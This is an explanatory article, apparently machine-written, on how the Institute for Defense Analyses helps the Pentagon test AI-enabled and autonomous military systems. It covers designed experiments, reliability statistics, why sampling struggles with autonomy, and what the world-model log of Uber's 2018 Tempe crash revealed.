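# How the Institute for Defense Analyses tests and evaluates AI-enabled and autonomous military systems

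## Operational testing and IDA's part in it

The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) is a non-profit corporation in Alexandria, Virginia, that does research for the United States government. Its researchers have long helped the Pentagon plan tests of new weapons and other equipment, watched those tests in the field and analysed the results. Most of this work supports the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which oversees realistic testing of major weapons and reports to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress. Since the mid-2010s, IDA's researchers have also worked on how to test equipment that uses artificial intelligence or makes decisions without a human operator. Officials in the Department of Defense need this research. The department has also called itself the Department of War since 2025, so recent documents use both names.

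### What operational testing is

An operational test is a trial of a weapon by the sort of people who will use it. Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the body of law on the armed forces, defines it as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" to determine whether the weapon is effective and suitable for use in combat by typical military users, together with the evaluation of the results.

Both halves of that definition affected the Air Force's test of a radar upgrade for its E-3 surveillance aircraft. The operational test office insisted on a cross-section of ordinary crew members, which ruled out people who had flown the engineering sorties. It also insisted on actual Soviet and other threats, and on eight combinations of terrain in the United States and Europe. GAO, the audit agency of Congress, describes the case in *Test and Evaluation* (1997).

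Developmental testing starts earlier than operational testing and serves the engineers. In *Acquisition Challenges of Autonomous Systems*, IDA researchers Tate and Sparrow (2018) group its purposes into characterization (how exactly is the system behaving?), diagnosis (why is it misbehaving?) and certification, which includes checking contract performance and readiness for operational testing. A developmental tester can put one component on a bench, hold everything else constant and stop when something breaks, whereas an operational tester wants to know whether the unit completed its mission.

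The Javelin, a portable anti-tank missile, shows why an army might need both kinds of test. After the first operational test, the Army judged the weapon suitable for combat. The operational test office disagreed and backed a further test to confirm its reliability. It also required soldiers to carry the missiles a representative distance before firing them. Missiles that had been carried then failed to leave the launch tube when the gunner pulled the trigger, because the restraining pin and wiring harness were badly designed. The Army redesigned the assembly. A technical test need not include carrying the missile before firing it. GAO found that, after more than 50 design changes, the Army still argued that passing technical tests was enough assurance, and planned no new operational test until more than a year into full production. The operational test office insisted on one before the production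 decision.

A report on an operational test judges a system's effectiveness, suitability and survivability and, if the system is a weapon, its lethality. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) defines these terms more broadly than everyday usage suggests. Effectiveness is the degree to which a unit equipped with the system can carry out its missions while an enemy interferes. A radar could meet every specification and still be ineffective if its crew could not act on what it showed them. Suitability is the degree to which troops can keep the system in satisfactory use in the field, and it covers reliability, maintenance, safety, training and the human interface, among other things. Survivability concerns the state of the system and its users after an attack, and whether they can resume the mission. Attacks include jamming and software intrusions as well as missiles.

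Many systems fail. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) gives the following counts of systems that fully passed, excluding partial passes.

| Verdict | Fiscal year 2025 | Fiscal years 2016–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Operationally effective | 4 of 11 (36%) | 89 of 167 (53%) |
| Operationally suitable | 3 of 13 (23%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Survivable | 6 of 12 (50%) | 40 of 132 (30%) |

The 2025 figures cover so few systems that different results for two or three programmes would change them substantially. The nine-year figures are a better guide. Over that period, about half of the systems that received a verdict were judged effective, and about half were judged suitable. In 10 of its 28 system evaluations in 2025, the office could not reach one or more of the verdicts because early testing had produced too little data.

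### The office Congress created in 1983

Operational testing is older than the office that oversees it. In 1971, according to a history by the National Academies, Congress began requiring reports of operational test results, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense told each military service to assign the testing to a field command independent of the developers and eventual users. Such agencies still plan and run the tests.

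Congress still had doubts. GAO's June 1983 testimony, *Adequacy of DOD Operational Test and Evaluation*, described a shortage of aerial targets and of simulators for enemy electronic warfare. GAO concluded that the department was fielding major weapons with little or no knowledge of how they would perform. There were also reports of conflicts of interest, because the acquisition officials who oversaw the tests belonged to the same community that was developing the weapons. Congress created the operational test office later that year. A senator who helped write the law defended it in the Congressional Record (1995), listing problems it was meant to prevent, including "guns that do not shoot, bombs that do not explode".

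The law protects the Director's independence. The President appoints the Director from civilian life, with the consent of the Senate and without regard to party, and must give both houses of Congress the reasons for any removal. The Director can take views directly to the Secretary of Defense without any other official's approval, and is independent of all department officials responsible for buying weapons. Under the same section of the U.S. Code, nobody may assign the Director responsibility for developmental testing, beyond giving advice, because the Director would then end up evaluating designs that he or she had helped to fix.

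Before a major weapon goes into full-rate production, the Director reports to the Secretary and to committees of Congress on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirmed that the weapon is effective and suitable. An annual report covers the rest of the office's work. On 30 September 2025, the office had 173 systems on its oversight list. In the preceding twelve months, it approved 87 individual test plans and published 43 reports.

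The office has limited power to stop a bad weapon. A companion provision, 10 USC 2399 (now section 4171), bars a major programme from going beyond low-rate production until initial operational testing is complete, but it doesn't require the weapon to pass. GAO noted in 1997 that the office can reduce the risk of inadequate testing but cannot ensure that only weapons with demonstrated effectiveness reach the production decision. The office does have authority over test plans, and it reports its findings to Congress.

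Military testers have long complained that the office asks for too much, and they told GAO that the extra tests were unnecessary, or unrealistic given their resources. GAO looked at 13 weapons and mostly sided with the office. For example, the Air Force saw no need for a mass parachute drop from the C-17 transport aircraft before the decision on full production. The office forced one, and the drop confirmed that turbulence behind aircraft flying in close formation could make parachutes partly deflate or collapse.

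The dispute has never ended. In December 1995 a conference committee was considering whether to abolish the office. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that in 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered staff cuts and a stoppage on a support contract interrupted the office's access to test data.

### IDA and the people it works for

IDA manages three federally funded research and development centers, which are private organisations that work for a government sponsor under a long-term agreement. The Systems and Analyses Center in Alexandria works mainly for the Office of the Secretary of Defense and does the weapons-testing work. The National Science Foundation sponsors the Science and Technology Policy Institute, which supports the White House science office. The Center for Communications and Computing works on cryptology for the National Security Agency at sites in Maryland, New Jersey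 and California.

The legal form matters because test data reveal where a weapon fails, and often how its manufacturer built it, which a competitor could use to win the next contract. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, a center of this kind gets more access than a normal contract allows, including to suppliers' proprietary data. In exchange, it must act in the public interest, be free of organisational conflicts of interest and not use what it learns to compete with private firms. IDA's *What Are FFRDCs?* says that all IDA employees are US citizens whose jobs depend on a security clearance.

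These rules make IDA independent of manufacturers but do less to make it independent of its sponsors, who pay for the work and review the relationship every five years, when they can end it. This is less of a problem for operational testing, because the sponsor is an office whose purpose is to find faults that others would prefer to overlook.

IDA also manages the repository of test data that the operational test office relies on, as GAO noted in 2026. That office is the main sponsor, but there are several others. IDA has supported the developmental test office since a 2009 law on weapons buying re-established the post of its director, according to the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering's *Institute for Defense Analyses*. The developmental test office commissioned, for example, the briefing *What Counts as Progress in the T&E of Autonomy?* (Tate, 2019). The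 Air Force Research Laboratory paid for an early study of how to license autonomous systems, *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016). The Pentagon's research and engineering staff, through its Assistant Director for Autonomy, sponsored a later paper, *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy* (Tate, 2021). The Chief Digital and AI Office, which issues the department's guidance on testing AI, is also a sponsor.

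### Two groups of researchers

The work on AI comes largely from two groups inside IDA, with rather different habits of mind.

IDA's Operational Evaluation Division primarily supports the operational test office. IDA's *Operational Evaluation Division* page gives its size as nearly 200 researchers, with backgrounds ranging from physics and statistics to psychology. A later IDA job notice, *Director, Operational Evaluation Division (OED)*, describes a programme of 120 staff-years, a measure of effort rather than headcount. Division staff observe tests aboard ships, submarines and aircraft. The division's test science team designs experiments and does power calculations, which estimate how likely a test of a given size is to detect a real difference in performance.

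Heather Wojton, an experimental psychologist, joined the division in 2015, led its test science research and later became its director, according to IDA's *Heather M. Wojton, Ph.D*. She and Daniel Porter wrote much of the division's early material on autonomy, including the roadmap *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), which Rebecca Medlin also co-wrote. Laura Freeman, a statistician who worked with them on an earlier briefing, later moved to Virginia Tech and by late 2024 was a senior adviser in the operational test office, according to DAU's *DOT&E OT&E/LFT&E Instruction Overview* (2024). It is normal for staff to move between IDA and its sponsor. The division's present director, Breeana Anderson, earlier helped roll out the department's testing manuals, according to IDA's *Breeana G. Anderson, Ph.D*.

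The other group formed around David Tate and David Sparrow and draws on several IDA divisions. Tate studied philosophy and mathematics before earning a doctorate in operations research. Sparrow spent 12 years as an academic physicist, joined IDA in 1986 and served for two years as a science adviser to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Tate and Sparrow tend to start from the decision that a test must support, whereas Wojton's colleagues tend to start from the test's design. They ask what argument would justify letting a machine do a particular job, and what evidence that argument needs. Such an argument, when made explicit, is called an assurance case. Introducing this line of work, the Naval Postgraduate School's *T&E of AI and Autonomy* says that because convincing evidence is so hard to produce, the military faces a choice between fielding systems of unknown trustworthiness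 and accepting tight limits on what it can field.

### AI-enabled, autonomous and learning systems

Testers have to distinguish between AI and autonomy, though the two terms are often used together. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) defines an AI-enabled system as any software, hardware or tool that operates in whole or in part using AI. A target-cueing aid that picks out possible threats in a sensor feed and alerts a human crew is AI-enabled, but the crew still makes every decision. An autonomous system has the authority to make decisions without human intervention. In its automatic mode, the Navy's Phalanx gun detects an incoming missile, tracks it and fires with no further human decision, and it did so for decades using rules that engineers wrote by hand.

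Tate and Sparrow use a stricter definition of autonomy, under which a machine must build its own model of what is happening around it, work out possible courses of action and choose one. Phalanx would be a weak example by that standard. An uncrewed submarine that hunts for mines out of radio contact and plans its own search as it goes would be a much clearer one.

Most of the difficulty for testers comes from how modern AI learns. It learns from examples, because an engineer who tried to write rules about shape and heat for spotting tanks in infrared images would soon run out of rules that worked. Developers collect many labeled images, called the training data, and feed them to a model, which is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. The model guesses what each image contains. A program measures how wrong the guess was and shifts each value slightly in the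 direction that would have reduced the error, then repeats the process across the whole collection many times. Developers use a second set of images, the validation data, to choose settings such as the size of each shift, and a third, the test data, to measure the finished model's performance. The Department of Defense also calls for an independent test set that the developers never see, with some situations unlike anything in the training data.

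Training produces a model that works without any rule an inspector could read. Tate and Sparrow compare its outputs to hunches, which become more accurate with training but still can't be explained. Two training runs on the same data can produce different models.

A learning system, as the term is used here, is one whose response to the same input can change over time, including after fielding. A trained model is not necessarily a learning system, because developers usually freeze its adjustable values before fielding it. An electronic-attack system could be a learning system if it tried several ways of jamming an unfamiliar radar and kept whatever worked for the next encounter. Tate and colleagues concluded in 2016 that traditional comprehensive testing is impractical or impossible for learning systems.

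*Operational Testing of Systems with Autonomy* (Wojton, Porter and colleagues, 2019) explains why machines should face more demanding tests than soldiers, even though nobody can read a soldier's reasoning either. The paper treats the soldier as a system the military acquires. Each recruit arrives after about two decades of field testing, and the underlying human design has been through tens of thousands of revisions. Because people have a general method of walking, a commander can assume without a test that an 18-year-old who can walk on asphalt can almost certainly walk on sand and snow too. A machine that has only been shown to handle asphalt needs separate evidence for sand and for snow.

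## What a limited number of test runs can show

A machine may need separate test runs on asphalt, sand and snow, but an operational test seldom has runs to spare. One run can use up a missile, a target and a day on the range. IDA's statisticians therefore use designed experiments. Before the test, they decide which conditions to combine in each run, so that a few dozen runs can support conclusions about many more situations. *Taking the Next Step* (Lillard and Freeman, 2014) recommended the method as a defensible way to decide how much testing is enough. It has worked well for ships, guns and missiles, but IDA's researchers do not think it is enough by itself for machines that make their own decisions.

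### How a designed experiment works

*Scientific Test and Analysis Techniques* (Freeman, 2014) uses a cargo ship that may have to cross mined water as its main example. The ship sails past equipment that simulates mines, while instruments record its magnetic field, its noise, the pressure it creates in the water, and its distance from the mine when a real one would have exploded. These measurements are called responses. Factors are the conditions that testers deliberately vary because they may affect a response. In this test, they are the ship's speed, its horizontal range from the mine, and whether it is using its degaussing system, which reduces its magnetic field. The settings of a factor are its levels. Speed and range each have three levels (low, medium and high) and degaussing has two (on and off), which makes 18 combinations.

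Varying all the factors in one set of runs takes fewer runs than changing one factor at a time. If speed and range are each limited to a low and a high level, and degaussing is either on or off, there are eight combinations, and the ship can make one run in each. Four runs have degaussing on and four have it off. The same eight runs also split evenly by speed and by range, so every run contributes to all three comparisons. A tester who changed one factor at a time would need four runs at a baseline and four more for each of the three changes, or 16 in all, to make the same comparisons.

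That tester would also miss interactions, which occur when the effect of one factor depends on another. ReliaWiki's *DOE Overview* gives the example of a chemical process in which raising the temperature alone increases the yield slightly and raising the pressure alone does nothing, but raising both increases it rapidly. An engineer who raised them separately would conclude that pressure didn't matter.

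The number of runs needed depends on how much risk of error the testers will accept. Detonation distances vary from run to run, so the average with degaussing on will differ a little from the average with it off even if the system has no effect. Confidence is the probability of correctly finding no difference when the system has no effect, and power is the probability of finding a difference when one exists. Freeman compared designs at 90% confidence for a difference of one standard deviation, the usual measure of how much results vary between runs.

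If the testers split n runs equally between on and off and already know the scatter, power grows with n and is roughly Φ(√n/2 − 1.645), where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve below x. The table applies this formula to the layouts Freeman considered.

| Runs | Combinations of speed and range, each with degaussing on and off | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | The four corners (low or high speed, low or high range) | 41% |
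| 16 | The four corners, twice | 64% |
| 18 | All nine | 68% |
| 20 | All nine, with the middle one twice | 72% |
| 28 | All nine, with the corners and the middle twice | 84% |
| 36 | All nine, twice | 91% |

The planners chose 28 runs. Eight more would have raised statistical power by only about seven percentage points. The medium levels are worth including because two points can only define a straight line, and a third shows whether the response curves between them.

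A test can have high statistical power and still be a poor test. Freeman warns against judging a test by its power to show that average performance exceeds a required value, because that calculation ignores the conditions of each run. A tester could achieve high power with every run at close range in calm water. A 2017 paper by Johnson, Medlin, Freeman and Simpson, in IDA's online Test Science Research Document Library, discusses planners who make a test smaller by sizing it for an irrelevant objective. Statisticians call this a Type III error, which means finding the right answer to the wrong question.

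What testers measure also affects how much a few runs can show. A hit-or-miss score is the same for a quick kill and a slow one. In *Improved Surface Gunnery Analysis with Continuous Data*, Ashwell, Lillard and Khoury (2018) replaced hit-or-miss scores from naval gunnery with the time taken to destroy the target. This allowed them to suggest changes to the Navy's tactics based on live-fire events for which other methods of analysis had fallen short.

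### How the method spread

This kind of planning is fairly recent in operational testing. Wojton, Avery and Simpson (2019), in *"How Much Testing is Enough?" 25 Years Later*, trace its spread to initiatives that the operational test office began in 2009. A 2010 study for the office found only a few programmes using designed experiments. That October, the office's Director told the military services' test agencies in a memorandum that a test design should contain a goal that reflects the whole mission, measurable responses, the factors that affect them, a plan for varying those factors across developmental and operational testing, and figures for power and confidence. Decision-makers could then weigh test resources against confidence in the results.

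One of the clearest gains came from a test of how much an air-to-air missile vibrates when an F-35 fighter carries it. The aircraft has several variants, and each can carry the missile in several places. The government required the contractor to use a statistical design, and its experts helped to build one that covered every combination. The contractor's chief engineer estimated the saving at $15 million, but Wojton, Avery and Simpson acknowledge that the department has no standard way to account for test costs, so the total savings across programmes are hard to establish.

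### What a clean record proves

Many requirements limit how often a system may fail, but a small test provides little evidence that a system meets them, even if it never fails during the test. If a system has probability p of failing in any one run, the chance that it completes n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%. For 30 runs, solving (1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 9.5%, so a system that fails almost one time in ten could still complete all 30 runs without a failure.

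To show a reliability of R at 95% confidence, a system must complete at least ln(0.05)/ln(R) runs without failure. That means 299 runs for 99% reliability and 2,995 for 99.9%. A single failure during the 99% test would raise the total to 473 runs. A system that is 99.9% reliable has a tenth of the failure rate permitted by the 99% standard, but it still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 runs.

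Before 2010, many testers avoided these calculations by using a rule of thumb that a reliability test should last at least three times the required average time to failure. Wojton, Avery and Simpson note that the rule implies high risks of wrong conclusions, which most of its users had neither understood nor chosen. The size of those risks depends on how many failures the tester allows. If failures occur at a constant average rate and the tester allows none, a system twice as reliable as required passes only 22% of the time. If the tester allows two, that system passes 81% of the time, but a system with only two-thirds of the required reliability passes 17% of the time.

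All of these figures describe one fixed mix of conditions. Ten factors with three levels each produce 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations of conditions. Testing each combination once, at ten runs a day, would take more than 16 years, and an eleventh three-level factor would triple that.

Designed experiments avoid the problem by testing only a small fraction of the combinations. Analysts fit an equation to the results, with one term for each factor, one for the curve in each factor's effect and one for each pair of factors that might interact. With ten factors, the equation has 66 terms, including a constant, and fewer than a hundred well-chosen runs can estimate them. The equation then predicts performance at all 59,049 combinations. This works if performance changes gradually from one condition to the next and nothing important depends on three or more factors at once.

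### Adding simulated runs

Testers also simulate conditions that they can't create or can't afford to create. Flight tests of the AIM-9X, a short-range air-to-air missile, are expensive, so the programme flew relatively few and simulated many more shots. The Navy hopes to do the same for torpedoes with a simulation that includes real torpedo hardware, according to a 2020 case study by Bartis and Rabinowitz in the Test Science Research Document Library.

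Simulated runs count as evidence only if the simulation matches reality, so testers must check it against live runs. IDA published a handbook on the statistics of such checks in 2019. A method that Metts and Miller developed in 2023 fits the same kind of equation separately to live and simulated torpedo results, then tests whether the two equations differ. For the Joint Air-to-Ground Missile, IDA's analysts had to design live shots that would both measure the missile's performance and validate its simulation.

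Miller and Duffy (2024), in *Determining the Necessary Number of Runs in Computer Simulations with Binary Outcomes*, recommend choosing the number of simulated runs based on the margin of error that testers want. By the standard formula, estimating a success rate at 95% confidence takes up to 385 runs for a margin of five percentage points and up to 9,604 for a margin of one point, and a computer can usually complete either number.

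### Why the method falls short for autonomy

In their 2019 review, Wojton, Avery and Simpson see substantial progress in statistical methods since 1994 but minimal progress in deciding how much testing AI and autonomous systems need. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) go further in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, concluding that statistical sampling cannot establish that such a system makes dependable decisions. Their argument depends on what testers don't know about the conditions of use and on how the machine's behaviour varies between conditions.

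Testers don't know the operating distribution, which is how often each kind of situation will arise in real use. Suppose a ground robot fails in 0.1% of runs in clear air and 15% of runs in smoke. In a test where 5% of the runs involve smoke, it fails about 0.8% of the time and meets a 99% reliability requirement. In a battle where smoke is present 40% of the time, it fails about 6% of the time, and an enemy who noticed the weakness would raise that rate by making more smoke.

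Testers don't know where an ordinary missile will be used either, but designed experiments handle this by reporting performance for each condition, so a commander who expects smoke can look up the result for smoke. This requires a list of the conditions that matter. For an autonomous system, Sparrow and colleagues' list would have to include the machine's internal status, memory, mission and training data as well as its surroundings. The machine's own choices also affect what it encounters next, since a vehicle that turns left will encounter different things from one that turns right. This is one reason the distribution of conditions can be unknown even without an enemy.

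An AI-enabled system's behaviour may also jump between neighbouring conditions. Physics can make a missile's miss distance vary smoothly with range, so a missile that lands close at two ranges will probably land close halfway between them. But small changes in a trained model's input can alter its output sharply. Suppose the model's failures all lie in a region that covers 1% of the conditions. Thirty runs at randomly chosen points would miss that region 74% of the time, and an equation fitted to those runs would predict success inside it.

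Success in one setting also may not carry over to another, because the machine may have succeeded for the wrong reason. Wojton, Avery and Simpson describe a hypothetical vehicle that learns to stay on the road. The ground beside most roads is a little higher than the road, so the vehicle might learn to treat a rise in the ground as the edge. It would pass every test on roads with kerbs or banks but might drive off a road without them. Wojton and Porter (2020), in *Briefing to the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board*, use a similar vehicle to show how a designed experiment could go wrong. If testers vary the visual contrast of the road edge, and the high-contrast edges are also raised, the results will show performance improving with contrast. A prediction based on those results would fail on a road with a bright painted edge and no rise.

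Wojton and colleagues used the comparison with an 18-year-old to illustrate this last difficulty in a 2019 presentation to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. A machine's way of moving, unlike a person's, might be specific to asphalt, so its record there is little evidence of how it will perform on sand, and testers have to count its runs on sand from zero. Showing 99% reliability on asphalt, sand and snow separately would take 299 clean runs on each, or 897 in all.

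People also fail in unfamiliar places, but they tend to fail in different ways. Sparrow and colleagues point out that machines with the same design and training are likely to share the same faults, so a whole force could fail at once. Ten copies of a robot in the same test are therefore not ten independent trials of its design. They may reveal ten times as much about wear or loose wiring, but if the shared software interprets a situation wrongly in one robot, it will probably do so in all ten.

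Sparrow and colleagues exempt some decision-making machines from this argument, including anti-lock brakes, which respond when a simple sensor reading crosses a threshold, and other systems that combine only a few inputs. Sampling alone also cannot verify some requirements for systems without AI. The military fields equipment containing explosives after analysis has put the chance of a catastrophe below one in a million, and demonstrating that rate would take about three million test runs without one. Engineers combine tests of this equipment with other evidence about how it works. Sparrow and colleagues want the same approach for autonomous systems, with an assurance case built from all the available evidence and instruments that record the machine's reasoning.

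How strongly the argument applies to a particular system depends on how abruptly the system's behaviour changes and how often it relies on misleading cues. Testers could investigate both. Wojton, Avery and Simpson propose doing this first, through exploratory experiments on how the machine makes decisions, and then using designed experiments to measure how well it performs. They compare skipping the exploration to testing an aircraft's flight limits without understanding aerodynamics. They also concede that no technique exists for determining how much exploration is enough.

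IDA also looked at research done elsewhere. *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems* (Haugh, Sparrow and Tate, 2018), written for a technical meeting between the United States and Britain, listed the difficulties that commercial, academic and government researchers had identified and the gaps in existing research. A 2020 literature review by Wojton, Porter and Dennis traced some of the problems to the systems' complexity and others to the way the department buys weapons, but made no recommendations. The roadmap by Porter and colleagues, which followed in May 2020, also covered possible solutions, because earlier defence studies of AI had only partly addressed how the department would certify such systems.

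### Methods that might fill the gap

A space-filling design scatters test runs evenly through the whole range of conditions instead of placing them at low, medium and high levels. This makes an abrupt change in behaviour harder to miss. Yi, Miller and Avery (2021) argue for planning simulations this way in *Space-Filling Designs for Modeling & Simulation*, and later IDA work covers versions that can leave out impossible combinations. With many factors, however, even a large design is sparse. A thousand runs spread over ten factors are about as dense as a grid with two levels per factor, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The runs also cover only the factors testers thought to include.

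Software testers have found that a fault often depends on just a few settings, so they use combinatorial designs, which look for the smallest set of runs that includes every combination of any two settings. Ten factors with three levels each have 405 such pairs, and about 15 runs can cover all of them, compared with 59,049 runs for every full combination. Those 15 runs can easily miss a fault that needs four particular settings at once, because any four factors have 81 combinations of levels and 15 runs can include at most 15 of them. Wojton, Avery and Simpson list combinatorial designs as suited to responses that are the same every time, such as a software defect. If a machine sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails in the same conditions, one success per combination is weak evidence that it will succeed again.

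Sequential testing lets testers plan as they go instead of fixing the whole plan in advance. Wojton and Porter suggest a series of experiments in which the first finds the factors that matter, the next looks for interactions among them, a third examines more complicated effects, and a final one checks the findings with new runs. They consider this probably the most efficient way to learn what drives a machine's decisions, because testers can use later runs to investigate anything odd in earlier ones. But if the first experiment leaves out a factor, such as the height of the road edge, testers have no reason to add it later. Wojton and Porter also expect that a single large learned model, with no separate parts to examine, would need far more data than a system built from modules.

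Bayesian methods combine new results with what testers already believe, and IDA has used them to estimate the reliability of Stryker armoured vehicles and F-35 components. For example, if testers begin by treating every failure rate as equally likely, 30 runs without a failure give a 95% upper bound of 9.2% on the failure rate. If they can also count 200 failure-free runs from developmental testing, the bound falls to 1.3%. But if the earlier conditions were so different that each earlier run should count for only a tenth of a new one, the bound is 5.7%. The result therefore depends mostly on a judgement about how well the earlier runs carry over, and that judgement is in dispute when a machine may have learned the wrong cue or its developers have since retrained it.

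*Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024), a journal paper from outside IDA, proposes combining evidence from simulations and tests of differing realism throughout a system's life. According to the paper, contractors, developmental testers and operational testers have different objectives, which makes their results hard to merge. Organisations that own test data may also be unable to share them for commercial or security reasons.

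**Searching for failures in simulation.** A computer can run a simulated machine many thousands of times, and a search program can steer each new run towards conditions in which the machine did badly. DeepTest, a tool described in the 2024 paper, alters the brightness, contrast, scale and rotation of images to find ones that a model gets wrong. Sparrow and colleagues regard efficient searching as one of the keys to the problem, though it may not be enough. Engineers can fix the failures that a search finds, but a search that finds none does not establish a failure rate, because its runs are not a sample of real use. Someone also has to decide whether each output was right, and it is often impossible to produce a complete set of correct answers.

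A simulation must include whatever the machine reacts to. Wojton and Porter give the example of a machine that judges whether a vehicle is a threat partly from the angle of the vehicle's gun barrel. If the simulated barrel never moved, testers would learn nothing about those judgements, even if the simulation reproduced the physics of the sensor perfectly.

Checking the simulation also requires live runs. In an illustration, Wojton and Porter accept a simulated success rate that is within ten percentage points of the live one. Measuring a live rate of about 90% that precisely, at 95% confidence, takes roughly 35 runs in a single set of conditions. Testers can use fewer runs with a statistical model that assumes the simulation's error changes gradually between conditions. But the simulation was supposed to remove the need for this kind of assumption when a machine's behaviour changes abruptly.

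### What the 2025 guidebook prescribes

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) adopts much of this reasoning. It states that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because their outputs are unpredictable, small changes in input can affect them, their models have many adjustable values, and they depend on training data in complicated ways. Frequent changes to the system add to the difficulty. Test teams therefore have trouble generalising from particular results to the judgements that engineers and buyers need.

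The guidebook recommends standard software testing for AI that follows rules written by people, such as an expert system. For machine learning, it calls for evaluating the data sets, the models trained on them and the complete systems that contain those models. The first edition leaves the testing of generative AI, and a fuller treatment of models that learn by trial and error, to later releases.

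Its main advice on test design is that test teams should join at the start of development and keep measuring as the model changes, because developers refine it repeatedly and each refinement needs a fresh evaluation. The Department of Defense presents this as part of a wider move from separate test events to continuous learning about a system. The approach resembles the sequential experiments that Wojton and Porter proposed, but spread over the life of a programme. It gives testers more chances to notice an odd result, but no way to judge when they have tested enough.

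The guidebook also recommends formal methods, which use mathematical proof to complement physical tests. A proof can cover every input within a defined range, including the points between test runs, so it accounts for any sudden jump in behaviour there. But engineers must first state the desired property in exact terms. They can do that for a rule such as "never exceed this speed", but it is much harder for "recognise a tank", which is why developers train models for that task.

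The guidebook also expands the test team's part in setting requirements. Developmental testers have traditionally helped to check that a requirement is testable in principle. For AI, the Department of Defense also wants them to consider whether a test programme for it would be workable. A requirement for 99.9% reliability in each of 20 kinds of terrain is clear and testable in principle, but testing it would take 59,900 live runs, all of them successful, unless evidence from one terrain carries over to another.

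## Testing how a machine decides

If testers knew why a robot had succeeded on asphalt, they could use that success as evidence of how it would perform on snow. Much of the work by Tate, Sparrow and their colleagues rests on this idea. They argue that testers must measure how a machine reaches its decisions as well as the results of those decisions. After ruling out statistical sampling, Sparrow and colleagues also ruled out relying only on black-box testing, which judges a system by its results.

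IDA researchers divide a machine's decision-making into perception, reasoning and selection. Perception turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings. Reasoning extends that description to things the sensors can't show directly, such as where another vehicle is heading. Selection picks a course of action. The machine keeps its description of the surroundings in a world model, a database that all three functions use.

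### A vehicle that hits a tree

*Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems* (Tate, 2019) uses the example of a vehicle whose goals include not crashing into trees. If it hits one, it may have failed to see the tree, to recognise it as a tree, to understand that trees block the way, or to plan a path round it. It may also have chosen to hit the tree to avoid something worse. The damage to the vehicle would look the same in every case.

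Tate doesn't specify which recordings would separate these causes, but Sparrow and colleagues' account of instrumentation suggests how testers could tell them apart. Raw sensor data would show whether the vehicle's cameras picked up the tree. If they did, a log of the world model would show whether the software had placed an object there and how it had labelled it. An object correctly labelled as a tree but marked as something the vehicle could drive through would point to missing knowledge about trees. If the world model did mark the tree as an obstacle, and none of the routes the vehicle considered avoided it, that would suggest a planning failure. If the vehicle considered a route that avoided the tree but rejected it, the scores it gave each route would show why. For example, a soldier might have been standing in the way.

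These causes need different repairs, and the last may need none. A failure to see the tree might require a new sensor, while a failure to recognise it might require only more training images. Sparrow and colleagues note that a model whose training pictures of cats show only house cats and tigers will probably do badly on cougars, even though its design and code contain no errors.

Reading the world model is harder than the example makes it look. The model may not resemble a person's picture of the scene, so testers have to translate it before they can compare it with the actual scene. It can also be entirely correct but lack information that would help the system perform well. A vehicle might correctly log how well its wheels grip the road, but brake much better on ice if it also had the temperature.

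Diagnosis also shows whether a repair is possible. Sparrow and colleagues use the example of a Doppler radar, which detects ground targets by their movement. If the radar misses fast-moving targets, it has a fault that engineers should be able to fix. With slow targets, wind can cause false alarms. Raising the detection threshold to remove these alarms makes the radar miss more real targets, so commanders have to choose which error they prefer. A stationary target may look exactly like its background, and there may be no available design that solves this.

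Small drones and robots have little space, power or capacity for extra weight to spare for recording equipment, and the equipment can alter the behaviour that testers want to observe. Tate and Sparrow also expect manufacturers to object, because they may see the instruments as an attempt to obtain trade secrets that the government never paid for.

### What Uber's log revealed

In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Three months later, Sparrow and colleagues offered four possible explanations. The software might have taken her for something harmless, such as a plastic bag, or misjudged where she was. It might have predicted that she would be out of the way in time. Or it might have identified the hazard correctly and left the response to the human driver, because it raised so many false alarms. They wrote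 that investigators would need the car's world model to find out.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) obtained that record. The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, so the sensors had worked. The software then relabelled her several times, as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it sometimes treated her as stationary and sometimes predicted that she would travel along the next lane.

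The car's software detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to then hold off braking for one second, because the company was concerned about false alarms. After that second, the car could no longer avoid the pedestrian within its braking limits, and the design didn't allow hard braking only to soften a collision. The software instead sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator, who had been looking down towards her phone, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact.

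The log therefore showed faults in perception, reasoning and selection, and none of the four explanations was complete by itself. Uber's test cars had already driven that route about 50,000 times, and the software still discarded an object's history whenever its label changed. Logs from an uneventful trip could have exposed the fault if anyone had looked for changing labels. Uber later corrected it. Fortune (2019) reported that the company told investigators its revised software would have begun braking more than four seconds before the impact.

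The case suits IDA's argument unusually well because Uber's software labelled objects, predicted their paths and planned the car's movements in separate steps, and recorded each result in terms an investigator could read.

### Exploring the decision envelope

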